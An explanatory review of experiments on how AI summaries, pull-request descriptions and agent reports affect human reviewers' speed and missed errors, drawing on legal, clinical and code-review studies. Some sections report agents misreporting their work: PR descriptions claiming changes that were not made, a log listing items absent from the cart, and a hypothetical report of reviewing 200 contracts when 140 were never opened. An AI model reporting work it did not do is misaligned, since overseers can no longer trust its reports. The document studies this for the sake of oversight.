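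Human summaries are imperfect too. For the experiment with AI judges, Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, 56% of all discrepancies were missing facts. Not all of these are mistakes, because a good short note leaves some things out on purpose. But the discrepancies make it hard to say how much an AI summary adds to the errors a reviewer would face anyway.

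### Where errors cluster in a long summary

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, divided AI summaries into five equal parts and scored how well the source supported the claims in each. The last part usually scored lowest, and the drop was steeper in longer summaries. With sources of about 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), long summaries by Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.76 in the first fifth and 0.61 in the last. Scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and then recovered.

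A reviewer who spot-checks only the opening claims of such a summary would be checking its most reliable part. However, the evidence comes from small, older models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Mistral 7B), and Mistral mostly did not show the pattern. The pattern may arise because a model attends more to its own earlier text as its output grows. Llama's attention to its own text was nearly four times as high in the last sentence as in the first, while Mistral's hardly changed. When Yang and colleagues had Llama summarize the source in pieces and merge the results, the score for the last fifth rose from 0.64 to 0.75, although merging summaries can introduce errors.

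## Experiments on reviewing documents with summaries

Experiments can test how summaries affect a review by giving people a decision to make, with or without a summary, then timing them and scoring their decisions. This is a more direct test than counting errors in the summaries, which isn't enough on its own because some omissions do no harm.

### Sorting news stories

The US government's SUMMAC test studied document review with summaries in May 1998, using 51 professional information analysts who each worked for about 16 to 20 hours. In one of its two main tasks, 21 analysts decided whether news documents were relevant to a given topic, such as prison overcrowding. Eleven computer systems produced the summaries, mostly by copying passages chosen to suit the topic. Each analyst judged 1,000 documents, seeing 960 as summaries, 20 as full texts and 20 as only the first tenth of the text. Mani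 and colleagues scored the decisions against relevance judgements that an earlier research programme had made from the full texts.

| What the analyst saw | Time per decision | F-score | Relevant documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 58.9 s | .67 | 41% |
| Summary of any length, as short as 17% of the source | 33.1 s | .64 | 44% |
| Summary limited to 10% of the source | 19.8 s | .53 | 56% |
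| First 10% of the text | 23.2 s | .42 | 69% |

The last column is calculated from the published shares of right and wrong decisions. Analysts took 44% less time with the longer summaries than with the full text, and their F-score was not significantly lower. With the 10% summaries, they took two-thirds less time but did significantly worse. Almost all the lost accuracy came from relevant documents they wrongly rejected. They wrongly accepted an irrelevant document in only 5–8% of decisions, depending on the version they saw.

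Recall could have been lower even though the difference was not statistically significant. A difference had to be at least 12 percentage points to be significant, and each analyst judged just 20 full texts. The answer key was also uncertain, because when several analysts judged the same full texts, they agreed unanimously on only 17% of them.

The analysts given full texts in SUMMAC didn't read them in full. At the average reading speed that Brysbaert estimated, a person reads about 230 words in 59 seconds, and the documents ran from 300 to 2,700 words. So SUMMAC compared summaries with skimming. Careful reading would have taken longer and would probably have caught more of the 41% that the skimmers missed.

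In the other main task, 24 analysts put each document into one of five categories or none. The systems did not know the categories, so these summaries were generic. The 10% summaries cut the time per decision by 40%, from 43.1 to 25.5 seconds. The longer summaries saved no time, at 43.2 seconds per decision. NIST's *TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference (SUMMAC)* (2000), a short overview on the US standards institute's site, describes decisions with the 10% summaries as "almost as accurate" as decisions with full text, because the 14% fall in F-score was not statistically significant. But recall fell from .45 to .34, so analysts found about a quarter fewer of the documents they were looking for.

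Tombros and Sanderson (1998), in *Advantages of Query Biased Summaries in Information Retrieval*, tested whether summaries work better when they address the reader's question. Twenty students had five minutes per query to mark the relevant articles in a list of 50 search results. Half saw summaries made of the sentences that best matched the query, and half saw each article's title and first few sentences. The students with query-based summaries found 66% of the relevant articles among those they examined, compared with 50% for the others. Of the articles they marked, 55% were relevant, compared with 44% for the others. They opened the full text of 1.3% of the articles, while the others opened 24%.

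The students with summaries also got through 13% more articles, but that advantage came from the amount of text on the screen. Tombros and Sanderson reran the comparison condition with as many sentences as the summaries had, and those students got through slightly more articles than the summary group. Their recall stayed at 48%. The choice of sentences in the summaries therefore made students more accurate but not faster.

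### Why approving work is harder

The "missed" column is a rough guide to *m*, the added chance of missing a flaw, because an analyst passing over a relevant story is similar to a manager signing a faulty contract. In both cases, the summary left out a passage in the source that should have changed the decision. Misses rose by about 3 points with the longer summaries and 15 with the 10% ones.

That can be a good trade for a news analyst. The 10% summaries saved 39 seconds per document, worth $1.09 at $100 an hour, and led to nine more missed documents per 100, so they pay off if missing a relevant story costs less than about $12. For the longer summaries, the break-even cost is about $36, but it would be under $10 if they actually reduced recall by 12 points, a loss the test could have failed to detect. Wrongly approving a contract or code would rarely cost so little.

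A reviewer's *m* is also likely to be higher. In SUMMAC, both the analyst and the summarizing system knew the topic, and a story about prison overcrowding tends to mention prisons often. A renewal clause, by contrast, appears once, in ordinary wording, and the person who asked for the summary may not have thought of it. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the SUMMAC documents on each topic were relevant, so analysts expected to find something, whereas a reviewer who finds one serious flaw in fifty items has less reason to keep looking.

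The SUMMAC summaries were also much longer relative to their sources than the ones people now use. At 17% of the original length, a summary of the sixty-page contract would be ten pages long and take about 17 minutes to read. The manager's half-page summary is 0.8% of the contract's length, a far lower ratio than any SUMMAC tested.

### Legal complaints

In a more recent experiment, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024, *Building a Better Lawyer*) gave people longer documents and a harder task. They had 206 law students from nine US law schools read three legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answer questions about them. The researchers randomly assigned each student to see a one-sentence AI summary next to the complaint, AI highlighting in the text, both, or neither. The highlighting shaded each word according to how much it had influenced the model as it wrote the summary.

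Students without AI help took 22 minutes on average. Those with only the highlighting took under 16 minutes, 30% less. Those with only the summary took as long as those with no help. Students who had both were faster than those with no help but slower than those with only the highlighting, although the evidence for that last difference is weak (p < .1).

Nielsen and colleagues measured quality in several ways and found no difference on any of them:

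- Correct answers to factual questions about the complaint ranged from 85.4% to 87.7% across the four groups.
- Students' ratings of whether the plaintiff ought to win did not shift.
- Their written reasons were about as long and as complex, and copied about as much from the complaint.
- They were equally likely to scroll to the end of the document.

The first measure is the strongest. The equivalence test on it rules out differences of more than about 7 percentage points, but a smaller loss could still matter in practice. The measures of judgement are indirect, because nobody graded whether a student's opinion of the case was sound.

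The summary failed to save time largely because of the questions students had to answer. For one question, they had to name the state in which a debt collector had an address for service. The summary of that complaint included only the allegation that the defendant had tried to collect a debt by giving false and misleading information, so students had to search the complaint anyway. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that a summary might work better for a different legal task, such as finding earlier cases with similar facts.

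It is less clear why the highlighting worked. Students with highlighting did no better on questions whose answers it marked, and the wrong answers followed the same pattern in all groups. In a related paper, the researchers found that highlighting did not change how the same students divided their time between the parts of a document. The students didn't seem overconfident either, although only about a third rated their own performance.

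Two features of the design probably kept quality similar across conditions. The experimenters chose only from the 58 complaints, out of 100 available, whose AI summaries two lawyers had both judged ready to publish, so the students never saw a bad summary. The students also had no time limit and could tell when they had found the right passage, so any difficulty would make them slower rather than less accurate. Nielsen and colleagues expect that under real time pressure the differences would appear in accuracy instead.

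They also describe an earlier, smaller study of the same tool by Norkute and colleagues in 2021. Two legally trained specialists checked AI-written one-sentence summaries of complaints for correctness and style. With the same kind of highlighting in the complaint, they needed 83 seconds per document instead of 148, a reduction of 44%. The saving came from highlighting that helped them check the summary, not from reading the summary in place of the complaint. A second method, which highlighted the words that appeared in both the summary and the complaint, saved no time. The study had only two participants, and they had to hand in acceptable work in every case, so it could not measure whether faster checking let more errors through.

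### Patient records

Researchers have run more trials in medicine than in law, partly because doctors spend so much time reading. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read and absorb a simulated primary care record. GPT-4 summarized one in 16 seconds, and clinicians scored its summaries slightly lower than those written by other clinicians (7.00 versus 7.39).

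Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, tested whether AI summaries speed up the review of patient records. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about the history of each of eight heart-failure patients. For half of the patients they had only the hospital's record system, and for the other half they also had an AI summary that followed a heart-failure template. They took 9.45 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.30 without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .46). They answered 86.7% of the questions correctly with the summary and 88.1% without. Practice reduced the time more than the summary did, with the average falling from 12.5 minutes on the first patient to 8.6 on the last.

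When physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for about 70% of the questions, and those who used it for more questions finished sooner. Verma and colleagues take this as a sign that summaries save time for people who use them. But the physicians chose when to use the summary. If a patient's summary happened to answer most of the questions, physicians would both use it more and finish sooner.

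A trial at Duke University's health system found a much larger effect. Gao, Balu and colleagues, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, tested an AI tool that searches a patient's whole record and answers questions about it, with a link to the evidence for each claim. Twenty clinical staff in seven specialties each completed ten realistic tasks, such as preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists, five with the tool and five with the record system alone. The tool cut the average time by 38%, from 9.67 to 6.03 minutes. The time with the tool includes writing requests and waiting for answers.

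Senior physicians graded the outputs from 0 to 10 without knowing which came from the tool. With the tool, scores were 0.84 points higher for completeness and about the same for accuracy and relevance. These averages are reassuring about ordinary quality but not about rare mistakes, because with 100 cases in each condition, one disastrous error would lower the average by at most 0.1 points. The Duke researchers also built the tool, and the physicians who graded the outputs had written the tasks.

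Participants rated their own performance slightly lower when they used the tool, but the graders did not rate it lower. Gao and colleagues suggest that finding information gives people a sense of familiarity with it that reading an AI's answer doesn't.

Summaries can also improve the quality of work without saving time. In *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes*, Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 93 Norwegian physicians to one of three versions of a patient record: notes from a single source, notes from several sources, or notes from several sources with summaries and charts. Each physician then wrote a case summary and a care plan for three real, de-identified patients with complex needs. Extra notes alone did not help. Adding summaries and charts raised the quality score by about 6.5 points over extra notes alone, but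 the physicians took no less time. It is unclear from the abstract whether AI wrote the summaries, and the trial can't separate their effect from that of the charts.

Results from everyday practice are more modest. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, 17 providers at a large academic health system spent 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit reviewing the record before they got an AI summarizer and 3 minutes 4 seconds afterwards, which is 18 seconds, or 9%, less. Each period covered about 8,000 visits. The providers who were slowest at first had the largest reductions, but some of that may be chance, because the study had no control group and people who happen to be slow in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

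These timings don't show whether clinicians make the same decisions from a summary as from the original. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that clinicians' treatment decisions changed when they read AI summaries of cases. The researchers checked whether poor summaries were to blame, and found that higher scores on standard automatic measures of summary quality were associated with fewer recommendations for a visit or further medical resources. The correlations were weak, but faithful summaries should produce none. The researchers suspect that the highest-scoring summaries play down clinically important details.

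### Savings that people feel

In several of these studies, users believed that they saved more time than was measured. Seven of the eight physicians in the study by Verma and colleagues expected the summaries to save them time, although the difference in their own results was small and uncertain. In *The Daily Dose* (2026), a study of AI summaries for radiation oncology staff, respondents estimated that together they saved about 560 minutes a day, but their estimates did not consistently correspond to shorter chart reviews.

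The same gap appears when doctors check an AI's draft instead of reading a summary of someone else's work. Stanford (2026) piloted a tool that drafts the summary of a patient's hospital stay. Physicians reported much less burnout but saved only a modest amount of time. epocrates' synopsis for doctors, *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), reports that physicians used the AI's text in their final note in 57% of the pilot's 384 discharges, and that missing details remained the main concern. In a small randomized trial at Kyoto University Hospital, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, eye doctors who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries 59 seconds sooner than colleagues who wrote from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance, but they took longer over referral letters.

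Lower effort is a likely reason for the gap. In the Duke trial, participants' ratings of effort and mental demand fell by 17 to 18 points on a 100-point scale, so the work became easier as well as faster. Easier work is valuable in itself, especially for people close to burnout. But surveys of reviewers measure how tiring the work feels, which is a poor substitute for the time saved in the break-even model. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, the registration of a 90-day randomized trial with 284 physicians, lists self-reported task load as the primary outcome and time as an exploratory one.

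### What readers learn from a summary

Reviewers often need to understand what they approved, and a score for the decision doesn't measure that. Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared how much people learn about a topic from an AI's synthesis and from web search. Their paper reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants, according to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025).

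*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how the first four experiments worked. In one, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and more like everyone else's.

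People might have found better information on Google, so a second experiment gave all 1,979 participants the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a single ChatGPT-style summary, and the pattern held. A third experiment compared Google's ordinary results with its AI Overview on the subject of healthier living, and in a fourth, other people rated the advice from the third. Across the experiments, recipients were less likely to adopt advice that came from the summaries, even when the summaries included live web links.

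Yun's explanation, in an account from New Mexico State University, where Yun teaches, is that ordinary search makes people pose queries, compare sources and put the answer together themselves, while a language model replaces these steps with a single text. If that is right, people would have spent much of the saved time learning.

The researchers asked people how much they had learned and examined the advice they wrote, so the experiments don't show that summary readers would have done worse on a test of their knowledge. The participants' reward did not depend on the quality of their advice, and a reviewer who has to answer for a decision may think harder. Reviewers also usually work from one document that somebody else has assembled, so they have less to discover and combine than the participants did. Still, the results fit what Gao and colleagues suspected about familiarity.

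### Where summaries saved time

The experiments differ in whether people could go back to the source, and that accounts for much of the difference in their results.

| Task | Access to the source | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| Match news to a topic (Mani and colleagues) | None | 44% less, or 66% less with 10% summaries |
| Put news into categories (Mani and colleagues) | None | 40% less with 10% summaries, none with longer ones |
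| Answer questions on a complaint (Nielsen and colleagues) | On the same screen | None |
| Answer questions on a patient (Verma and colleagues) | Record system open | 8% less, possibly chance |
| Complete a clinical task (Gao and colleagues) | Record system open, with instructions to verify | 38% less |
| Write a care plan (Steinsbekk and colleagues) | Notes included | None, but better plans |

Analysts in SUMMAC had no source to check the summaries against, so they spent no time checking. They saved the most time, but they missed documents because they could not check. When people had the source, the time they saved depended on how often they needed it. The law students needed it for nearly every question. The physicians in the study by Verma and colleagues turned to the record for about three questions in ten, even though the summary template and the questionnaire both concerned heart failure,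 so a summary that suits the question does not guarantee that people save time.

The Duke participants checked their work and still saved more than a third of their time. Without the tool, they had to search through notes, laboratory results and reports in different parts of a record system. The tool replaced that search, and its links to the evidence made checking quicker. A summary of a single document that the reviewer already has open replaces only the reading, so there is less time to save.

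Most of these tasks also had a clear stopping point. Law students could stop when they had answered every question, and Duke participants when they had completed the form. Part of a contract review is similar, because the manager knows some of the questions in advance. The rest is a search for clauses that may not exist, with no clear point at which it is complete. A summary can shorten that search mainly by leading the manager to stop sooner, which also raises the chance of missing a clause.

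## Summaries of code changes

A code reviewer can usually check the description against the whole diff, because a pull request shows them side by side or one click apart. Whether the description saves time therefore depends on how much of the diff the reviewer still reads, and whether they read the right part.

### Checking a description against a diff

Suppose an AI agent has changed seven files in the code of an online shop and written this description:

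> This change adds a 5-second timeout to calls to the payment service so that checkout no longer hangs when the service is down. The payment client and its tests are the best place to start. The other five files only pass the new setting along.

The diff shows the seven files one by one, and some parts of the description are much cheaper to check against it than others.

| Part of the description | How the reviewer can check it |
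|---|---|
| The timeout is 5 seconds | Find one line in the diff |
| The change includes tests | Look at the list of changed files, then read the tests |
| Checkout hung when the service was down, and this fixes it | Run the code, read the bug report or ask the author |
| The other five files need little attention | Read the other five files |

The last part saves the most reading, but verifying it takes the most work. If one of the five files also removed the check that stops the shop from charging a customer twice, a reviewer who followed the suggested order would reach that file last or not at all.

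A diff seldom shows why the author made a change, so an AI system that has only the diff has to guess the purpose. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a system at Meta that looks for the purpose in the developer's conversation with the coding agent, the agent's plans and any linked tasks. A separate step summarizes the diff without access to those materials, and a model then scores how far the summary diverges from the purpose, on a scale from 0 to 100. A high score can mean that the agent skipped something the developer wanted or added something risky that nobody requested.

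ARCTIC inferred the purposes of 121 AI-written changes, and these matched the purposes a researcher had written down, with an F-score of 0.86. People sorted 118 changes into five levels of divergence. ARCTIC chose the same level 64% of the time and was usually one level off otherwise. It was good at recognizing changes that did what the developer wanted and changes that failed almost completely, but poor at telling moderate from significant divergence.

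Developers seem to get more descriptions than they used to, but not better explanations. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% of respondents said that descriptions lacking needed context had become less common since AI-assisted coding, while 20% said they had become more common. But 42% said they more often had to spend extra time understanding poorly explained requests, while 25% said they did so less often. Interviewees said that AI-written descriptions often left out why the author had made the change.

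Advice on which files to read first could matter a good deal. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), a study of 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects, reports that files shown later in a pull request more often contained bugs that reviewers missed and that had to be fixed afterward. Reviewers may tire as they read, or the kinds of file that tend to appear last may be more error-prone. If attention is the cause, a good reading order would help, but a bad one would make reviewers more likely to miss flaws in the files it put last.

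AI systems are not yet reliable at choosing what reviewers should look at first. One part of ARCTIC is meant to mark the places in a diff that most deserve attention, which makes it closer to a critique than a summary. Maddila and colleagues tested it on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem. Its top five places included the location of a real problem in only 10% of these changes, compared with 3% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. Newman and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that directing reviewers' attention can make them worse at finding defects on their own.

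### Descriptions that do not match the code

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents opened in popular open-source projects. In 406 of them, or 1.7%, the description clearly did not match the code. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 4.5% for Cursor, but below 1% for Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Devin.

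These figures come from a scoring rule, since nobody could read 23,247 diffs:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

Each part runs from 0 to 1. Scope measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code. File types measures whether the request changes the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests. Task type measures whether the wording fits the request's label, such as bug fix or new feature. A request scoring below 0.61 counts as a clear mismatch.

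A request with a zero for file types can score at most 0.6, so the rule always flags it. A request with a zero for one of the other parts can still score 0.7 and pass. The rule doesn't compare the described behaviour with what the code does. If the diff for the online shop set the timeout to 5 minutes instead of 5 seconds, the score would be the same.

To test the rule, two annotators compared descriptions with code in 600 requests. The rule had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.548, so it missed nearly half of the mismatches that the annotators considered clear. These figures are consistent with the rule finding 23 of 42 clear mismatches and wrongly flagging 8 other requests. The 19 it missed make up 3.3% of the 569 requests that it passed. If the same share of all passed requests had clear mismatches, the true rate of clear mismatches would be about 4.6%. It may be lower, because the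 sample contained an unusually large share of low-scoring requests.

Neither figure measures subtle mismatches well. Gong and colleagues counted a description as matching even if the annotators found it only partly accurate, and a wrong number or a reversed condition rarely changes a description's length or the file types it mentions.

The breakdown of mismatch types covers a wider set of 432 requests whose descriptions the annotators judged partly or wholly inaccurate. In 45.4% of them, the description listed changes that the agent had not made. This resembles overclaiming, where an agent reports work to its user that its trace shows it did not do. In 22.0%, the description left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was generic or unfinished text. Most of the annotated requests outside the 600 were included because the rule had flagged them, and the rule is best at detecting missing files,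 so these shares probably overstate how common invented changes are compared with omissions.

### Why mismatched requests fare worse

Projects accepted 28.3% of the mismatched requests and 80.0% of the others. The gap is large, but much of it comes from one agent.

| Agent | Mismatched requests | Accepted if mismatched | Accepted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 | 3.4% | 59.4% |
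| OpenAI Codex | 128 | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Cursor | 31 | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| All five | 406 | 28.3% | 80.0% |

When Copilot's requests are excluded, projects accepted about 62% of the mismatched requests and 82% of the others, so the gap shrinks from 52 points to 20. Many of Copilot's mismatched requests were probably unfinished. Of the inaccurate Copilot descriptions, 74% claimed changes that the agent had not made. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A maintainer who closes an empty request does so because there is nothing to accept, not because the description is misleading.

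The mismatched requests that projects accepted took 55.8 hours to merge on average, compared with 16.0 hours for other accepted requests. The first average covers only 115 requests. The breakdown by agent includes 112 of them, which average about 34 hours, and this implies that the other three averaged hundreds of hours. Codex is the only agent with a significant difference on its own (38.6 hours against 5.7).

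Mismatches remained associated with lower acceptance and slower merging after Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but they could not control for code quality. An agent that loses track of its task may write both bad code and a bad description, and a project would then reject the pull request because of the code. The figures also don't show that reviewers noticed the mismatches. About a quarter of the flagged pull requests were still merged.

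Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, which used the same public collection of agents' pull requests. They compared 24,014 merged pull requests from agents with 5,081 from people. They used language models to turn each description and each diff into a list of numbers, then measured how similar each description's list was to its diff's. The average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people with one model, and 0.83 and 0.78 with another. They conclude that agents describe their changes at least as consistently as people do.

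The two results are compatible. Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged requests, which excludes nearly three-quarters of the mismatches that Gong and colleagues found. Their measure also captures whether two texts are about the same thing, which is true even if a description says a timeout was added and the diff removes one. With the first model, even the worst-matching request out of 29,000 scored 0.63, and 0.94 is hard to interpret without scores for descriptions paired with the wrong diff. When Gong and colleagues tried a similar method with a different model, it flagged 60% of all requests, and only 8% of the flagged requests in the test sample were clear mismatches. Agents' descriptions are therefore usually about the right change, but neither study shows how often the details are correct.

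### Descriptions and review time

Early evidence that AI descriptions save time comes from a 2023 trial version of Copilot that wrote text for pull requests, including summaries and lists of changes. Xiao, Hata and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions*, compared 18,256 pull requests containing this text with 54,188 others from the same projects. After they weighted the two groups to make them similar, requests with Copilot text closed 19.3 hours sooner and had 1.57 times the odds of being merged.

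Review time in this study is the time from opening a request to closing it. The median request changed 44 lines, which would not take 19 hours to read, so nearly all the saving must be waiting time. Part of the saving may also come from the weighting. Xiao and colleagues balanced the requests on description length, among other characteristics, but Copilot itself makes descriptions longer (a median of 1,825 characters with it and 343 without). Balancing on length gives extra weight to human-written requests with unusually long descriptions, which people may write mainly for difficult changes. Before weighting, the median review time was about four hours shorter with Copilot (12.2 hours, against 16.1 without).

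The study is more useful for showing how developers edited the AI's text, which they did in 311 requests. Most often they deleted some of it, and one developer cut a line about improved readability and performance. Their additions often included information that a diff does not contain, such as links to related issues, the purpose of the change and how they had tested it.

*How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, which covers 33,596 pull requests, finds that more structured descriptions also go with faster responses. Codex, the agent that uses the most headings and lists, had the highest share of requests merged (83%) and the shortest median time to a final decision, 0.02 hours (72 seconds). An average reader gets through fewer than 300 words in that time, so in most such cases whoever merged the change had probably already looked at it elsewhere or hardly looked at it at all. Codex also makes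 smaller changes than some of the other agents, so its speed is weak evidence that headings and lists speed up review.

Meta has run randomized trials, which avoid these problems, but they tested AI-written fixes instead of descriptions. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, studied a tool that writes patches to address reviewers' comments. In the first trial, in late 2024, both the author and the reviewer saw the patch. Reviewers with the tool spent 6.7% longer looking at each change than those without it, and changes spent 5.5% longer in review. Engineers said they felt they had to check the patches before approving a change, although the tool was meant to help authors.

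For the second trial, Meta collapsed the patches so reviewers saw one only if they opened it. The extra viewing time fell to 1.2% and the extra time in review to 0.4%, and both could easily be due to chance. Code authors applied the AI's patches about as often as before, in just under 11% of the cases where a comment called for a fix.

AI descriptions could also add checking time, but a description, unlike a patch, may replace some of the reviewer's own work by reducing the searching. Meta's trials measured time but not missed flaws, so they can't show whether the extra checking was useful.

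### AI review comments

AI systems can also review the code change themselves and leave comments for the human reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cites earlier studies in which AI reviewers could reduce manual effort but sometimes added comments without shortening the wait for a decision.

Xu, Medappa and Tunc used GitHub's launch of Copilot's code review feature in February 2025 as a natural experiment in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). After projects adopted the feature, maintainers initially received many more pull requests. Over time, people submitted fewer, but the increase in requests from automated accounts lasted. Projects handled people's requests faster than before and those from automated accounts more slowly.

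The AI's comments may not have caused either change in speed. People's requests also became significantly smaller, and small changes are usually quicker to review, while requests from automated accounts became larger. Most of the automated accounts followed fixed rules, for example to update a software dependency. AI agents wrote only about 1.7% of the requests in the data, so the slowdown is weak evidence about reviewing their work.

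In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 68% of developers said AI had made their reviewing faster and 11% said slower, while 78% thought it had improved the quality and 4% thought it had made it worse. Yet developers who used AI for review, or saw more AI comments, did not find it any easier to keep up with the volume of requests. Those who used it had slightly more difficulty than those who did not.

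The likely reason is that people with long queues are more inclined to try AI, as several interviewees had done. Reviewers could also be faster at each review and still fall behind. A reviewer who needs 20% less time per request but receives twice as many spends 60% more time reviewing. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it didn't measure actual speed.

Some of the saved time also goes into handling the AI's output. More than half of the respondents said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and a similar share said the comments were too long or complex at least that often. The comments were hard or slow to verify at least half the time for 28% of respondents, and 46% worried at least that often that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Newman and colleagues collected strategies for most of the problems developers reported with AI review,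 but found none for this worry.

### How closely people review AI-written changes

Reviewers may look less closely at a change if its description and automatic comments make it look ready. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As reviewers gained experience with agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller, and approval of human-written ones in the same projects fell over the same period. The paper interprets this as reviewers becoming habituated and approving by reflex.

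That is plausible, but experienced reviewers might also have learned which requests they can safely approve, or how to get better work from the agent. Fewer comments could mean that reviewers paid less attention or that the code had fewer flaws. The data don't include how many flaws each reviewer missed, which would distinguish between these explanations.

People say they review AI-written changes differently. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 respondents ranked eight review activities by how much time they spend on them, once for human-written changes and once for AI-written ones. Seven activities changed rank significantly, but checking complicated logic did not. The ranks show how people divide their time, but not whether they spend more or less of it overall.

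There is some indirect evidence on whether lighter review lets more defects through. At the company where people came to review a smaller share of changes, He and colleagues checked how often developers opened a bug fix within a week of merging a request. Developers did this 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written requests than after their other requests. But they also opened requests for new features 4.8 points more often, which suggests that they were busier. The difference between the two increases was 0.3 points and could easily be chance. He and colleagues call the result suggestive because they could not tell whether a fix concerned the code in the earlier request.

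When Meta's ARCTIC system finds little wrong with a code change, the author can review and approve it without a colleague. Maddila and colleagues report that nobody has traced a defect to a change approved this way, but engineers reverted 0.33% of these changes, compared with 0.17% of ordinary ones. Only 78 authors a week were completing these reviews, so the higher rate may come from very few reverts.

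### Defects found with and without a description

No published controlled experiment appears to have measured how many defects reviewers find with and without an AI-written description of a code change. Meta's trials measured time, and they tested patches rather than descriptions. A 2024 test of *DeputyDev* (2025), an AI code reviewer at the Indian health company Tata 1mg, was also designed to measure review time. It excluded the largest quarter of pull requests, where reviewers can miss the most and a good summary would help them most.

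The gap matters because companies are already building products around such descriptions. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) reviewed 50 documents in which companies, maintainers and developers discussed how to adapt pull requests to coding agents. Several include proposals to save the agent's whole session for the reviewer, and 22 include complaints that the prompts and decisions behind AI-written code get lost. None of the 22 includes a test of whether that record helps reviewers find defects.

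Treude and Baltes plan an experiment in which developers will review AI-written changes in one of four conditions: with the diff alone, with the diff and the prompt that produced it, with the diff and a short summary of the reasons for the change, or with the diff and the full session record. The researchers will measure defects found, false alarms, correct decisions and time. Comparing the diff-only and summary conditions would give a direct estimate of *m*, the added chance of missing a flaw, which could be negative.

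Such an experiment would need about 290 reviews of flawed changes in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed flaws from 20% to 30%, as in the break-even example. At 20 minutes per review, the four conditions would take almost 400 hours of developers' time. A company that merges thousands of changes a week would also care about a rise from 20% to 22%, but detecting that would take more than 20 times as many reviews.

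## Agents' plans, logs and reports of their own work

An agent that compares prices on the web or reads through a folder of files often leaves nothing as compact to check as the diff a code reviewer can open. The full record is its trace, which can run to hundreds of steps, so most people supervise an agent through three shorter texts: the plan it writes beforehand, the log on the screen while it works, and its final report.

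Suppose the purchasing manager asks an agent to check 200 supplier contracts for automatic renewal.

| Text | What the manager might read | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Open each contract, note the renewal terms, list those that renew automatically" | Whether the agent has understood the task | Whether the agent will follow the plan |
| Log | "Searched all files for 'automatic renewal'. Opened 60 files." | What the agent did | What it should have done and didn't |
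| Report | "I reviewed all 200 contracts. 31 renew automatically." | The result, and any problems the agent admits | Whether the agent did the work it describes |

The plan and the report look fine. A manager can tell from the log that the agent never opened 140 of the contracts, but only if they remember that there were 200.

The log that an interface shows usually mixes the agent's actions with the agent's own commentary, which can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who had a browsing agent order food. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart held two.

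### Approving a plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), the largest experiment on reviewing agents' plans, gives little support for the idea that such review is an easy way to prevent damage, even though plans are short and can be corrected before the agent acts. In the experiment, 248 people supervised an agent through six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying off a credit card. Some participants could only read the agent's plan, while others could edit it. Three of the six plans were flawed. One of these put buying 10,000 euros and selling 5,000 dollars in a single step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped one of the transactions.

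Of the participants who could only read the plans, 79–97% trusted each flawed plan. Being able to edit did not make people's trust more accurate. Editors improved the currency plan slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, but they worsened all three plans that were already sound. In the simplest task, setting an alarm, the agent succeeded 75–82% of the time after people edited the plan and 89–95% of the time when they did not.

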